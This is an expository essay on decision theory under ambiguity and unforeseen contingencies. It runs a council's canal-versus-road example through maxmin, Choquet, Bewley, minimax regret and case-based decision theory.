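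To allow for agents who suspect that their models are incomplete, Halpern and colleagues add two numbers. One is the probability *ξ* that an action will produce something the agent's models can't explain, and the other is the value *v** of learning something unforeseeable. The value of an action becomes:

*ξ* × *v** + (1 − *ξ*) × (the value according to the agent's current models)

Unlike *u*, *v** includes the benefit of making better decisions afterwards. Suppose the tribe values each day with the ritual at 9, a day without sunrise at 0, and each following day at 0.9 times the day before. Performing the ritual for ever is worth 9/(1 − 0.9) = 90. According to the tribe's own model, skipping it once and then resuming is worth 0.9 × 90 = 81. If the tribe thinks skipping has a 0.1 probability of revealing something inexplicable, it should try this only if:

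0.1*v** + 0.9 × 81 > 90

So *v** must be above 171, almost twice the value of the tribe's current life. If the sun failed to rise on most days even after the ritual, the ritual would be worth much less and a smaller *v** would be enough. People whose current model predicts a good result therefore have little reason to test it. The council is in the same position, since its table predicts 3.6 from the canal.

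## Rules for ambiguity and whether they cover missing states

Theorists have proposed several rules for agents who have a full list of states but no single probability for each. An agent who suspects that the list is incomplete also seems to need caution, so some have asked whether the same rules could work for both problems.

### Three rules for ambiguity

The standard test for these rules is Ellsberg's urn, which holds 30 red balls and 60 that are green or blue in unknown proportion. Many people prefer to bet on red rather than green, but on "green or blue" rather than "red or blue", each time choosing the bet whose chance of winning they know. According to Karni, Maccheroni and Marinacci (2022), in *David Schmeidler's contributions to decision theory*, nobody knew how to model this pattern properly until the early 1980s. Schmeidler then saw that a model could either give the agent several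 probability distributions or let the probability of "green or blue" differ from the sum of the probabilities of green and blue.

Schmeidler and Itzhak Gilboa developed the idea of several distributions into *maxmin expected utility*. The agent has a *set of priors*, *C*, which contains every probability distribution compatible with its information, and it values an act by the lowest expected utility that any of them gives:

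V(*f*) = min<sub>*p* in *C*</sub> Σ<sub>*s*</sub> *p*(*s*) × *u*(*f*(*s*))

Every prior for the urn gives red a probability of 1/3, but green could have any probability from 0 to 2/3. At worst, a bet on red wins with probability 1/3 and a bet on green with probability 0. A bet on "green or blue" wins with probability 2/3 under every prior, but a bet on "red or blue" may win with a probability of only 1/3. The rule therefore picks red over green and "green or blue" over "red or blue", which are the popular choices.

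If the merchants and engineers again put the probability of growth between 0.4 and 0.7, the canal is worth 0.4 at worst. The road is worth 2 under every prior, so the council improves it.

Maxmin replaces the sure-thing principle with two weaker axioms. Under *certainty independence*, mixing each of two acts with the same sure result does not change which is better. Under *uncertainty aversion*, someone who is indifferent between two acts never objects to tossing a coin between them. A bet on green or a bet on blue might have no chance of winning, but a coin toss between them wins with probability 1/3 whatever the urn contains.

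*Choquet expected utility*, named after the mathematician Gustave Choquet, uses a *capacity*, *v*, in place of a probability. A capacity gives larger events at least as much weight as the smaller events they contain, but the weights of separate events need not add up. In the urn, red could have a weight of 1/3, green 0, blue 0 and "green or blue" 2/3. Karni and colleagues take the gap of 2/3 as a measure of the ambiguity. To value an act, the agent orders the states from the best result, *u*<sub>1</sub>, to the worst, *u*<sub>*n*</sub>, and calculates:

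V(*f*) = Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *u*<sub>*i*</sub> × [*v*(the best *i* states) − *v*(the best *i* − 1 states)]

If the council gives growth a weight of 0.4 and stagnation 0.3, the canal is worth 10 × 0.4 + (−6) × (1 − 0.4) = 0.4, the same as under maxmin. The unassigned 0.3 goes to the worse result. With other capacities, the rule can also describe people who enjoy ambiguity, which maxmin cannot. Under Schmeidler's main axiom, *comonotonic independence*, mixing two acts with a third does not change their ranking if the states, ordered from best to worst result, come in the same order for all three. Such acts do well and badly in the same states, so none of them can hedge another.

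The economist Truman Bewley kept the set of priors but gave up completeness. In Bewley's theory, act *f* is better than act *g* only if all the priors agree:

Σ<sub>*s*</sub> *p*(*s*) × *u*(*f*(*s*)) > Σ<sub>*s*</sub> *p*(*s*) × *u*(*g*(*s*)) for every *p* in *C*

The canal is better when the probability of growth is above one half, and the road is better when it is below, so the council cannot rank them. Bewley added an assumption of *inertia*, that people keep to their existing plan unless an alternative is better under every prior. The council would therefore carry out whichever project it had already voted for.

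### The rules start from a list

Each of these rules divides all of the agent's belief among listed states. Svetlova and van Elst point out that many theorists who set out to capture true uncertainty criticized the single prior but kept the assumption that the list is exhaustive. The maxmin council rejects the canal because trade might stagnate, without considering railways. If the merchants and engineers put the probability of growth between 0.55 and 0.7, the canal would be worth at least 2.8 and the council would dig it under the same rule.

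Missing states can still lead people to choose as they do with Ellsberg's urn. Walker and Dietz (2011), in *A representation result for choice under conscious unawareness*, describe an oil trader who can think of only two relevant states, peace and war in the Middle East. Either is compatible with a wide range of oil prices. The trader would rather win $1,000 if a roulette ball lands in one of 13 pockets out of 37 than if an oil contract pays more than $1.1 million. The trader would also rather bet against those 13 pockets than against the oil contract. No single probability for the contract paying that much fits both choices, because it would have to be below 13/37 and the probability of the opposite below 24/37, so the two would sum to less than 1. The trader understands the roulette wheel completely but knows they are missing something about the oil market.

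### One state, several results

Ghirardato (1995), in *Coping With Ignorance*, models someone who knows their states are too coarse, so each act leads to a set of possible consequences in each state instead of a single one. In an example that Dekel and colleagues use to explain the model, a saver has thought about rain but not about revolution, and an investment in Haiti may return 10 or −100 whatever the weather. The saver values this pair of returns by giving weight *a* to the worse one and 1 − *a* to the better one.

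Suppose the council suspects that the canal might be worth either 10 or −10 if trade grows. The canal's value is then:

0.6 × [10(1 − *a*) − 10*a*] + 0.4 × (−6) = 3.6 − 12*a*

The road is better once *a* is above about 0.13.

This model also explains why beliefs might not add up. The council gives growth 0.6 and stagnation 0.4, but "trade grows" no longer guarantees a busy canal. The council therefore commits none of its belief to a busy canal specifically and 0.4 to an idle one. These sum to less than 1, although the council is certain that the canal will be one or the other, because the remaining 0.6 is assigned to the two outcomes together and not divided between them. If the council always expects the worst, so that *a* is 1, Ghirardato's rule gives the same values as a non-additive rule. *Understanding the nonadditive probability decision model* (Mukerji 1996) similarly finds that people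 who know they have not anticipated everything will have non-additive beliefs, and that a certain kind of caution can then lead them to choose by Choquet expected utility.

These results give Schmeidler's mathematics a second use, but the council still has to supply the −10. Dekel and colleagues object that Ghirardato takes the agent's sets of consequences as given, and that an observer has no obvious way to identify them. If the council had never doubted that growing trade would fill the canal, it would write down a set containing only 10, and the model would give the original 3.6.

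### Telling a missing state from a vague probability

Ambiguity and missing states can produce the same choices, so Dekel and colleagues asked whether the two could be formally distinguished. In *A Model of Limited Foresight*, Kochov (2009) distinguishes them by looking at choices over time.

In Kochov's example, two investments, R and L, make payments over several periods. The payments depend on a series of coin-like shocks, but each investment's total is always $10. R's payments depend on the next shock, so a person can easily see that they offset each other and values R at $10. L's payments depend on later shocks, and the person values L at less than $10. Uncertainty about probabilities cannot explain the lower value, because someone who foresaw every shock would know that L pays $10 under any probabilities. One period later, the person can see how L works and values it at $10.

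Kochov uses a set of priors over foreseen events to represent a person who knows they are unaware of something. Within each event, the person assigns a cautious value to results they cannot work out, which in the simplest version is the worst possible value. *A behavioral definition of unforeseen contingencies* (2018), the published successor to Kochov's paper, makes the same assumption about awareness. In *Asset Prices Under Knightian Uncertainty*, Frydman, Johansen and colleagues (2021) apply sets of priors to investors who face unforeseeable changes in dividends, and predict that the relationship between share prices and dividends will also change unforeseeably.

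Kochov's test seems to work better for distant events than for new concepts. The observer has to know every shock to design the contract L, and nobody in 1820 could have written an equivalent contract about railways. Someone who foresaw all the shocks but could not do the arithmetic would also undervalue L.

Knowing that one's picture is incomplete does not have to lead to a set of priors. Schipper (2024), in *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility*, describes an agent who has a single probability for "something new turns up". Before the agent has any names for the things it might meet, it can still think about whether the third will be new or the same as the first. Suppose it has made *T* observations and found *k* kinds of thing. The probability that the next is new is:

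(*αk* + *θ*) / (*T* + *θ*)

*θ* reflects how much novelty the agent expected at the start, and *α* determines how much past novelty makes it expect more. A known kind that has turned up *n* times has probability (*n* − *α*)/(*T* + *θ*). If *α* is 0.5 and *θ* is 1, a council that has recorded 30 projects and 3 kinds of result gives novelty a probability of about 0.08. With 20 kinds of result, the probability rises to about 0.35. This rule is more sensible than the version of De Morgan's rule that Karni and Vierø mention, under which more variety in the past makes novelty less likely.

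Schipper shows how an observer could work out both parameters from the agent's bets. But like De Morgan's rule, the underlying theory assumes that the order of the observations doesn't matter, and it doesn't assign a value to whatever turns up.

### How much should the council charge for the unlisted?

A common way to build a set of priors is *ε-contamination*, which Kochov uses in one example. The agent starts with its best guess at the probabilities and allows a share, *e*, of the probability to go anywhere. A cautious agent then gives weight 1 − *e* to an act's expected utility under the best guess and weight *e* to a bad result. The council could use this to allow for unlisted possibilities, but it would have to choose the bad result.

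Suppose it charges each act with that act's own worst listed result:

- Canal: 3.6(1 − *e*) − 6*e* = 3.6 − 9.6*e*
- Road: 2(1 − *e*) + 2*e* = 2

The road becomes the better choice once *e* is above 1/6. Now suppose the council charges both acts with the worst result anywhere in its table, which is −6:

- Canal: 3.6(1 − *e*) − 6*e* = 3.6 − 9.6*e*
- Road: 2(1 − *e*) − 6*e* = 2 − 8*e*

The canal scores higher by 1.6(1 − *e*), so it ranks first for every *e* below 1. As with Karni and Vierø's utility for unknown consequences, a penalty that is the same for both acts cannot change their order.

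If the council counts each act's own worst result against it, an act can look safe because nobody has thought hard about it. This rule may appeal to the council because the canal seems the bigger gamble, but the road looks immune only because the council wrote down the same result for it in both states. If one councillor pointed out that floods could destroy the road and leave the town with a result of −6, the road's worst result would fall to −6, however unlikely the flood was.

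Caution can therefore reverse the choice only if the council thinks one act is more exposed to surprises than the other, perhaps because a thirty-year loan leaves more time for them to occur. The council has to base that belief on experience, because it can't derive it from any of the rules for ambiguity.

Walker and Dietz find the same difficulty in the models of Mukerji and Ghirardato. They consider a government that can cut greenhouse gas emissions by 50% or 30%, and does not know whether the climate is very sensitive to these gases. So much is unknown that either policy might lead to almost any result in either state. The two policies then have identical sets of consequences, so under these models the government must be indifferent between them. It must also be indifferent to whether the climate is sensitive, which is plainly wrong.

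Walker and Dietz solve this by having the government assign probabilities, within each state, to each policy's possible results. They can then define *ignorance aversion* as a preference for the better understood of two acts with equal expected payments. For example, a government might choose wind farms over pouring iron into the oceans to stimulate plankton that absorb carbon dioxide. The solution gives sensible answers, but it requires the government to assign probabilities to results whose causes it can't name. People turned to the rules for ambiguity because they found such probabilities hard to justify.

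### Regret and robust decision making

Some planners avoid probabilities altogether. Under *minimax regret*, a rule that Savage discussed in 1951, the agent calculates how far each act falls short of the best act in each state, and picks the act whose largest shortfall is smallest. The road falls short of the canal by 8 if trade grows, and the canal falls short of the road by 8 if trade stagnates, so the council's two options tie.

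The tie disappears once the list changes. If somebody adds a state in which a railway arrives and the canal is worth −10, the canal's largest regret rises to 12 and the road wins. Suppose instead that somebody adds the *option* of building a railway, which would be worth 14 if trade grows and −8 if it stagnates:

| Option | Regret if trade grows | Regret if trade stagnates | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
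| Canal | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| Road | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| Railway | 0 | 10 | 10 |

Once the council knows about the railway, minimax regret selects the canal over the other original option, even though the council would not build the railway. Adding an option doesn't change the values of the others under expected utility or maxmin, so those rules don't depend on a full list of acts in the way minimax regret does.

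*Robust decision making*, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed for long-term policy, uses computers to test a plan in hundreds or thousands of scenarios. Analysts look for the conditions under which the plan fails, then change the plan and test it again. In the 2000s, RAND researchers tested the long-term plan of the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, which manages water in southern California, in 200 scenarios. The plan did badly mainly when three things happened all at once: rainfall dropped sharply, less water soaked into the ground and climate change reduced the supply of imported water. The agency could prepare for this combination without first agreeing on how likely it was.

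The computer varies only what the analysts have told it to vary, so running more scenarios does not help if they all lack the same factor. But analysts can vary effects as well as causes. A council that tested its plan at every level of trade, with anything from no barges to a full canal, would cover the numbers a railway would produce, even if nobody had thought of a railway. It would learn that the loan is dangerous if traffic stops following trade. To decide whether to worry about that, it would still need some view of how it could happen.

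### Too much caution?

Maxmin ignores everything except the worst prior. The canal's expected utility could be as high as 5.2, but a maxmin council would reject it even if the engineers could show that it might be worth 500. One reply is that the set should contain only priors that the evidence supports, so a council that finds the rule too timid may have included some that it doesn't believe. Another is to give the best case some weight. *Hoping for the best while preparing for the worst* (2024) belongs to a line of work that goes back to a 1951 proposal by the economist Leonid Hurwicz. If the worst case has weight *α*, the canal is worth:

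0.4*α* + 5.2(1 − *α*) = 5.2 − 4.8*α*

The council digs if *α* is below 2/3. Using *α* makes the rule less extreme, but the evidence about trade doesn't help us choose *α*, and two councils with the same set of priors could still disagree.

### Plans that change with the news

Agents with several priors may also make plans that they later want to abandon. Suppose someone draws a ball from Ellsberg's urn and will announce whether it is blue. Before the announcement, a maxmin agent prefers a bet on "green or blue" to a bet on "red or blue". If the ball is blue, both bets win. If it isn't, the agent conditions each prior on that, and red then has a probability of at least 1/3, while green's could be zero, so the agent now prefers "red or blue". The agent can predict from the start that it won't prefer its original bet after either announcement.

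Grant, Guerdjikova and Quiggin (2019), in *Ambiguity and awareness*, describe three ways in which theorists respond:

- Some allow only sets of priors that never cause such reversals.
- Some accept that plans will change.
- Some have the agent keep its plan, even though its choice then depends on results that can no longer happen.

In this example, restricting the set to prevent the reversal also removes the agent's original preference for "green or blue". The set has to combine every possible probability of "not blue" with every possible probability of red given "not blue", so the probability of red ranges from 1/9 to 1, even though everyone knows that 30 of the 90 balls are red. *Partially Identified Ambiguity* (2026) studies an enlarged set of beliefs that makes plans consistent, and examines when the agent can use this set without changing its original ranking of actions that do not depend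 on the data.

An agent that discovers a state it had missed should often change its plan. Kochov proves that, under standard assumptions, agents whose plans are always consistent over time must have foreseen everything. Kochov therefore requires consistency only for acts whose results depend on events the agent already foresaw. A council that drops its canal project after discovering railways meets this condition. The agent with the urn has discovered nothing new, so Kochov's argument does not justify its reversal.

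### How a set of priors changes as awareness grows

In the model of Grant and colleagues, unawareness itself creates the set of priors. Suppose growth has a probability of 0.7 if no railway comes and 0.4 if one does. A council that has never thought of railways cannot formulate this, but it might meet conflicting evidence and treat every figure between 0.4 and 0.7 as reasonable. When it becomes aware of railways and gives one a probability of 1/3, the range shrinks to a single figure:

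(2/3 × 0.7) + (1/3 × 0.4) = 0.6

Each true-or-false proposition the agent discovers doubles the number of states and halves the number of basic priors from which it builds its set. An agent who is aware of everything has one prior left and chooses by expected utility. Ghirardato similarly finds that people who perceive the world accurately come to resemble Savage's agent as they perceive it in more detail.

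This is an attractive explanation of why experts might disagree about growth, but the model covers only part of the railway problem. The results of the acts the agent considers can depend only on propositions it is already aware of. In the model, a railway can therefore change the probability that trade grows, but it cannot empty the canal while trade is growing.

*Ambiguity under growing awareness* (Dominiak and Tserenjigmid 2022) describes the opposite change. The agent has a single prior before the discovery and may have a set of them afterwards, because it is confident about the old states and unsure about the new ones. Under the paper's rule, *reverse full-Bayesianism*, every new prior keeps the old probability ratios. The council would keep growth and stagnation in the ratio 3 to 2, but might give the railway any probability from 0.05 to 0.2. The canal's expected utility would then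 range from 2.92 to 0.88, and a maxmin council would improve the road. A council that settled on a probability of 0.1 for the railway would calculate an expected utility of 2.24 for the canal and dig it.

The two accounts seem to fit different discoveries. Learning why old figures conflicted can narrow a range of probabilities, while learning of something with no track record introduces a new probability that people are unsure of. *Learning under unawareness* (2022) allows for both over time, since newly discovered states start out ambiguous and become less so as evidence accumulates. In 1820 the council would have had very little evidence about railways to narrow the 0.05–0.2 range, and waiting for more would have meant delaying the canal.

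## Case-based decision theory: choosing by past results in similar problems

The council has almost no evidence about railways, but it can find out what happened when other towns dug canals or mended roads. Gilboa and Schmeidler, who also developed maxmin expected utility for agents with a full list of states, proposed a theory without states in *Case-Based Decision Theory* (1995). In this theory, people choose the act that has produced the best results in similar problems. Gilboa and Schmeidler's *A Theory of Case-Based Decisions* (2001) offers it as an alternative to expected utility for problems that don't come with states and probabilities, and where nobody can easily construct them.

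One of their examples is President Clinton's decision whether to intervene in Bosnia. To list the states, Clinton's advisers would have had to describe every way the armies in Bosnia, neighbouring countries and America's allies might respond to each option. Remembering earlier interventions was much easier. The Gulf War and the capture of the Panamanian ruler Manuel Noriega had gone well for American forces, while the Marines had suffered heavy losses in Lebanon. Gilboa, Schmeidler and Wakker (2002), in *Utility in Case-Based Decision Theory*, suggest that Clinton might have opposed the intervention if the two successes had never happened, or if there had been many episodes like Lebanon.

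### Scoring acts from memory

A *case* consists of a problem *q* that somebody faced, the act *a* they chose and the result *r* they obtained. The agent's *memory*, *M*, is the set of cases it knows about, which can include other people's. A *similarity function*, *s*(*p*, *q*), gives a number from 0 to 1 for how closely the past problem *q* resembles the present problem *p*. As before, *u*(*r*) is the utility of a result. The agent chooses the act with the highest score:

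U(*a*) = Σ<sub>(*q*, *a*, *r*) in *M*</sub> *s*(*p*, *q*) × *u*(*r*)

The sum for each act covers only the cases in which somebody chose that act. Suppose the council knows of three canals and two roads:

| Past project | Similarity to the council's problem | Utility of the result | Similarity × utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| First canal | 0.8 | 8 | 6.4 |
| Second canal | 0.5 | 4 | 2.0 |
| Third canal | 0.2 | −6 | −1.2 |
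| First road | 0.9 | 2 | 1.8 |
| Second road | 0.9 | 2 | 1.8 |

The canal scores 7.2 and the road 3.6. If somebody proposes a railway and no town has built one, the railway scores 0 because its sum has no terms, so the council still digs the canal.

In this formula, similarity weights take the place of probabilities, but they don't have to add up to one. They add up to 1.5 for the canal and 1.8 for the road. The council doesn't need a list of states, because it judges its canal by what happened to the other canals. But if all three were dug before railways existed, the council can't learn from their results how a canal does when it competes with a railway.

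### Aspiration levels

An act that nobody has tried gets a score of zero, so it matters which result counts as zero. Gilboa and Schmeidler call this result the agent's *aspiration level*. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1996), in *Case-Based Optimization*, write it into the formula as *H*:

U(*a*) = Σ<sub>(*q*, *a*, *r*) in *M*</sub> *s*(*p*, *q*) × [*u*(*r*) − *H*]

Now a past result counts in favor of an act only if it was better than *H*. If the council hopes for at least 5, the first canal's result still counts in favor of digging, but the results of the other two canals and both roads are disappointments.

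| Act | Score if *H* = 0 | Score if *H* = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Dig a canal | 7.2 | −0.3 |
| Improve the road | 3.6 | −5.4 |
| Build a railway | 0 | 0 |

With an aspiration level of 5, the council builds the railway. It does so whenever *H* is above 4.8, because the canal's score, 7.2 − 1.5*H*, is then negative.

An agent *satisfices* when it settles for an act that is good enough instead of looking for the best one. A council with an aspiration level of 0 satisfices because it already knows an act with a positive score, so it keeps choosing among the acts it knows and never tries a railway, however good one might be. A council whose aspiration level is 5 does experiment, but only because every act it knows has fallen short of that level. If it had several untried acts to choose from, they would all score 0 and it would have to pick one arbitrarily.

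The formula treats an untried act as if it would yield exactly the aspiration level, *H*. This level therefore functions similarly to the utility that Karni and Vierø assign to unknown consequences. A council with a high aspiration level is in effect optimistic about any act it hasn't tried, such as building a railway, but having high aspirations seems an odd reason to fund one.

Case-based decision theory doesn't need a list of states, but it still needs a list of acts, so the council can choose the railway only if somebody has suggested it. If nobody has, a council with an aspiration level of 5 will dig the canal, which scores −0.3, because the only alternative scores −5.4. The negative scores could at least serve as a signal to look for other options before borrowing. Expected utility has no equivalent signal, because raising or lowering all the utilities by the same amount doesn't change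 how it ranks the acts.

### Sums, averages and similar acts

Because the formula adds up past results, an act can score highest just because it has been tried often. If the council knew of ten roads like the two in the table, the road would score 18 and beat the canal, although no road had done better than 2. This makes sense under Gilboa and Schmeidler's second interpretation, in which past use changes how much a person wants an act instead of providing information about it. People then form habits when utilities are positive, and get bored and want change when they are negative. This interpretation suits a person choosing lunch better than a council choosing between a road and a canal.

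Another version divides each act's score by its total similarity, which gives a weighted average:

- Canal: 7.2 / 1.5 = 4.8
- Road: 3.6 / 1.8 = 2

Ten roads would still average 2. But the average doesn't reflect how much evidence there is. If the only canal the council knew about were in a distant country, with a similarity of 0.01 and a utility of 9, digging would have an average of 9.

Neither version uses the results of one act to evaluate another. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1997), in *Act similarity in case-based decision theory*, describe a woman thinking of buying a house in a neighbourhood where she used to own a different one. She has never lived in the new house, so the basic formula gives it the same score as a house in a neighbourhood she doesn't know. The problem is worse when acts vary continuously. Under the formula, someone who has offered to sell at £100 and at £102 has learned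 nothing about offering to sell at £101.

Their solution is to measure similarity between pairs, each made up of a problem and an act:

U(*a*) = Σ<sub>(*q*, *b*, *r*) in *M*</sub> *s*((*p*, *a*), (*q*, *b*)) × *u*(*r*)

The sum now covers every case in memory, no matter which act *b* someone chose. Similarity has to be judged between pairs of problems and acts because how alike two acts are can depend on the circumstances. For example, driving on the left in New York is more like driving on the right in London than like driving on the left in London.

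The railway loses the advantage of having no record if the council knows of a similar case. Suppose it has heard of a colliery where horses pull wagons along rails. The colliery's similarity to the proposed railway is 0.6, and its result has a utility of 3. At an aspiration level of 5, the railway scores 0.6 × (3 − 5) = −1.2, so the canal is ahead again at −0.3.

This version can also allow for a threat that nobody has thought of. Suppose a nearby town once borrowed heavily to deepen its river, then lost the traffic when a rival town dug a canal, and give that result a utility of −10. Borrowing for a canal resembles borrowing for a river, so the similarity might be 0.5, while mending a road hardly resembles it at all, say 0.1. If *H* is 0 and the other numbers stay the same, the scores become:

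- Canal: 7.2 − 0.5 × 10 = 2.2
- Road: 3.6 − 0.1 × 10 = 2.6

The council now improves the road without having thought of a railway or estimated the chance of one. This seems to be the best thing the theory offers the old councillor, who has only past upheavals to go on. But the conclusion depends entirely on the two similarities. A councillor who considers canals modern and rivers outdated could lower the 0.5 to 0.1, and the council would again choose to dig.

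Gilboa and Schmeidler also extend similarity to whole cases, including their results. If a ten-mile canal was worth 4 to its town, a council planning a twenty-mile canal might expect a value closer to 8, even if it remembers no canal worth that much. In this version, the agent imagines the present act having various results and judges how closely each imagined case resembles the remembered ones. The agent can then expect results that nobody has had before, but it needs a list of possible results, which the simpler versions don't need.

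### The axioms

Savage derived probabilities from how a person ranks acts. Gilboa and Schmeidler derive similarity in a comparable way, but they need more than one ranking. They keep the past problems and past choices fixed, vary the results, and ask how the person would rank the available acts after each possible history. The 1997 paper takes utilities as given and uses five axioms:

- *Order*: after any history, the person can rank all the acts, and the rankings never run in a circle.
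- *Continuity*: if one act is at least as good as another after each of a series of histories, it is still at least as good after the history that the series approaches.
- *Additivity*: if two histories both favour one act over another, so does the history obtained by adding their results together.
- *Neutrality*: if every past result was exactly at the aspiration level, the person is indifferent between all the acts.
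- *Diversity*: for any four acts, and any order of those four, some history would lead the person to rank them in that order.

Additivity does most of the work, because it makes past results count as separate pieces of evidence that the person adds up. Suppose the council remembers one canal with a similarity of 0.5 and one road with a similarity of 0.9, and counts only results of the same act:

| History | Canal's past result | Road's past result | Canal's score | Road's score |
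|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 | 2 | 3 | 1.8 |
| Second | −1 | −2 | −0.5 | −1.8 |
| The two added together | 5 | 0 | 2.5 | 0 |

The canal is ahead in both histories, so it has to be ahead in their sum. Gilboa and Schmeidler accept that additivity can fail and do not present it as a requirement of rationality. It can fail, for example, when the council learns from the results which resemblances matter. If every canal in hilly country had failed and every canal on flat ground had succeeded, the council would pay more attention to hills, and the weights would change.

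Diversity is a technical condition, and it excludes some sensible preferences. For example, an investor might rank selling 200 shares between selling 100 and selling 300, whatever had happened in the past. Diversity rules out this preference if there are at least four acts.

When there are at least four acts, the axioms determine the similarities up to a choice of unit and, for each past case, a constant added to every act's similarity to that case. So an observer can learn from the council's choices how much more a canal resembles a past project than a road does, but not how much either resembles it in absolute terms.

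The 2002 paper also derives utility. If raising one past canal's profit from £1,000 to £2,000 exactly offsets some improvement in a past road's result, and raising it from £5,000 to £7,000 offsets the same improvement, then the two increases must be worth the same to the council. In a second derivation, the person imagines that past cases happened many times over. One of its axioms requires that any evidence for an act, repeated enough times, can outweigh any evidence against it. Gilboa and colleagues point out that this excludes a voter who refuses to support a candidate convicted of embezzlement, however many good deeds the candidate has done. A council might likewise reject all canals if one had burst its banks and drowned a village.

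### Learning in repeated problems

A satisficing agent can keep choosing a mediocre act forever. Gilboa and Schmeidler show that an agent facing the same problem repeatedly can avoid this by adjusting its aspiration level, provided the adjustment is both realistic and ambitious.

A *realistic* agent keeps moving its aspiration level towards the best average result any act has given it so far. An *ambitious* agent either starts with a very high level or occasionally raises its level to a fixed amount above that best average. These increases must never stop, but they must become so rare that the share of periods in which they happen shrinks to zero.

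Suppose a carrier chooses every week between sending goods by road, which is always worth 2, by barge, worth 4, and by wagonway, worth 7. If the aspiration level is 10, each week on the road lowers the road's score by 8, each week by barge lowers the barge's by 6, and each week on the wagonway lowers the wagonway's by 3. The carrier always picks the highest score, which keeps the three scores roughly level, so it uses each method in inverse proportion to these losses. At other fixed aspiration levels the long-run shares would be:

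| Aspiration level | Road | Barge | Wagonway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 33% | 33% | 34% |
| 10 | 20% | 27% | 53% |
| 7.1 | 2% | 3% | 95% |

A very high aspiration level makes the carrier try every option about equally often. As realism lowers the level towards 7, the carrier comes to choose the wagonway most of the time. A carrier that was ambitious but never realistic would keep switching almost at random.

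If the carrier instead starts with a level of 3 and happens to try the barge first, it is satisfied. Realism then raises its level towards 4, and the carrier never discovers the wagonway. Occasionally raising the level to 4.5 makes the barge unsatisfactory, so the carrier tries something else.

The theorems cover results that vary at random, provided each act's results are independent draws from a fixed distribution with a finite mean and variance. If a realistic agent starts with a high enough aspiration level, then with a probability as close to one as we like, the share of periods in which it chooses an act with the highest expected utility tends to 100%. How high the level must start depends on the distributions, which the agent doesn't know. An agent that keeps raising its level reaches the same result with probability one, whatever the distributions and starting level.

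Unlike a Bayesian, such an agent has no initial probabilities that could wrongly rule out the true distribution.

The theorems don't help the town, because it will dig its canal only once. They also assume that all the options are available from the start and that their prospects stay the same, but a railway is a new option that makes an old one worse. The carrier might cope fairly well in practice because, unlike a council with a thirty-year loan, it can switch. If the wagonway suddenly became useless, a few bad weeks would push its score below the others', and the carrier would switch without needing to know why.

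Gilboa and Schmeidler say they did not design the theory for repeated problems. They think it is most plausible in novel situations, where experimenting has little point because what people learn will be out of date before they can use it. So the guarantee applies where a long record would also let people list the states and estimate their frequencies. There is no comparable guarantee for the novel problems that motivated the theory.

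### Can expected utility do the same job?

In *Conceptual foundations*, a chapter of their book, Gilboa and Schmeidler (2001) accept that expected utility could probably describe any application of their theory, given a rich enough state space and elaborate enough probabilities. Their theory can also describe any application of expected utility, if the agent's memory contains enough hypothetical cases. Matsui (2000) gives a formal equivalence result in *Expected utility and case-based reasoning*.

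This makes it hard to tell from people's choices which theory they are following. For example, a council that never tries a railway may be satisfied with canals, or it may believe that railways would do badly. If its canals disappoint, the satisficing council will try a railway without learning anything new about railways. An observer could still explain this switch with expected utility by supposing that the council takes a failed canal as evidence that railways would do better, though that would be a strange belief.

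The equivalence matters much less to someone who has to make the decision. As with Kreps's subjective states, an observer derives the states and probabilities from the council's choices, but the council has not chosen yet. It could make up the probabilities, but Gilboa and colleagues objected to that in their criticism of Savage's axioms.

### Imagined cases and empty memories

The basic case-based theory uses only results that occurred. If an investor doesn't buy a share and its price then doubles, the investor's memory contains only the result of not buying. In Savage's framework, the investor can also work out what buying would have earned.

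Ignoring what might have happened can lead to absurd choices. Suppose a landowner offers the town a guaranteed payment worth 20 not to dig along the canal route. Nobody has made such an offer before, so the council has no past cases of accepting one. With an aspiration level of 0, accepting scores 0 and digging scores 7.2, so the council turns down a certain 20. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1992), in an earlier version of *Case-Based Decision Theory*, mention that the theory does not distinguish between certain and uncertain acts.

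They can avoid this result because they let memory include hypothetical cases of what the agent knows or believes would have happened. The council can add the case "accept the offer, receive 20" with a similarity of 1, and accepting then easily scores highest. But imagined cases bring back the old difficulty, because the council could add "dig a canal, lose the traffic to a railway, receive −10" only if it had already thought of railways. It would also have to decide how much weight to give an imagined case relative to a real one, which is very close to deciding how probable the imagined case is.

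The derivations of the formula also depend on imagination. The agent doesn't have to consider what would happen in states that may never occur, but an observer who wants to measure its similarity function has to ask how it would choose if the past had been different. Gilboa and colleagues note that people who have never known starvation or long unemployment may be unable to imagine them, so their second derivation uses only results the person has experienced.

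If nothing in memory resembles the present problem, every similarity is zero, so every act scores 0 and the theory gives no reason to choose one over another. That is reasonable, but the theory is less satisfactory when the resemblance is slight. If we divide all the similarities in the council's table by ten, the canal scores 0.72 and the road 0.36, so the council still digs the canal. The averages don't change. An agent with a set of priors would become more cautious as its evidence got weaker, but the case-based formula doesn't make the council more cautious when its five examples are barely relevant.

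### Using both theories

Gilboa and Schmeidler regard case-based decision theory and expected utility as complementary. They believe that people reason with a mixture of general rules, probabilities and analogies, and they describe their own theory as "just as idealized" as the existing ones. They claim that it describes some problems more naturally. Expected utility is the natural choice when people can list the states and estimate probabilities from a long record, while reasoning from cases is more natural for a problem like Bosnia.

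They also argue that analogy is the more basic of the two, because people derive both rules and probabilities from it. The council's 0.6 supports this, because to get it by counting the towns where trade grew, somebody first had to decide which towns were similar enough to include. *Case-Based Decision Theory* (Eichberger and Guerdjikova, 2020) surveys later work that uses cases to form beliefs and predictions as well as to choose acts.

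Assigning each theory its own kind of problem doesn't much help a council that can't tell which kind it has. The canal looked like an ordinary investment with a good record, and the council easily wrote down two states and their probabilities. Under that division, it would have used expected utility and left the railway out of its list of states.

*Theories and cases in decisions under uncertainty* (2020) combines the two approaches in a single model, so the agent doesn't have to choose between them in advance. The agent gives some weight to each of several theories and some to past cases. After each observation, it multiplies each theory's weight by the probability the theory assigned to that observation. If the agent gives no weight to cases, this is ordinary Bayesian reasoning. According to HEC Paris's *Black swans upend logic so we rethought decision models*, the balance between theories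 and cases may also depend on a person's education and style of thinking.

When something happens that was very unlikely under every theory, the theories lose weight relative to cases. Suppose the council divides 0.9 of its weight equally between two theories about trade and canals and gives the other 0.1 to cases. A busy canal then empties while trade is growing, an event with probability 0.01 under each theory. The theories' combined weight falls to 0.009. If the weight on cases stays at 0.1, cases now have about 92% of the total.

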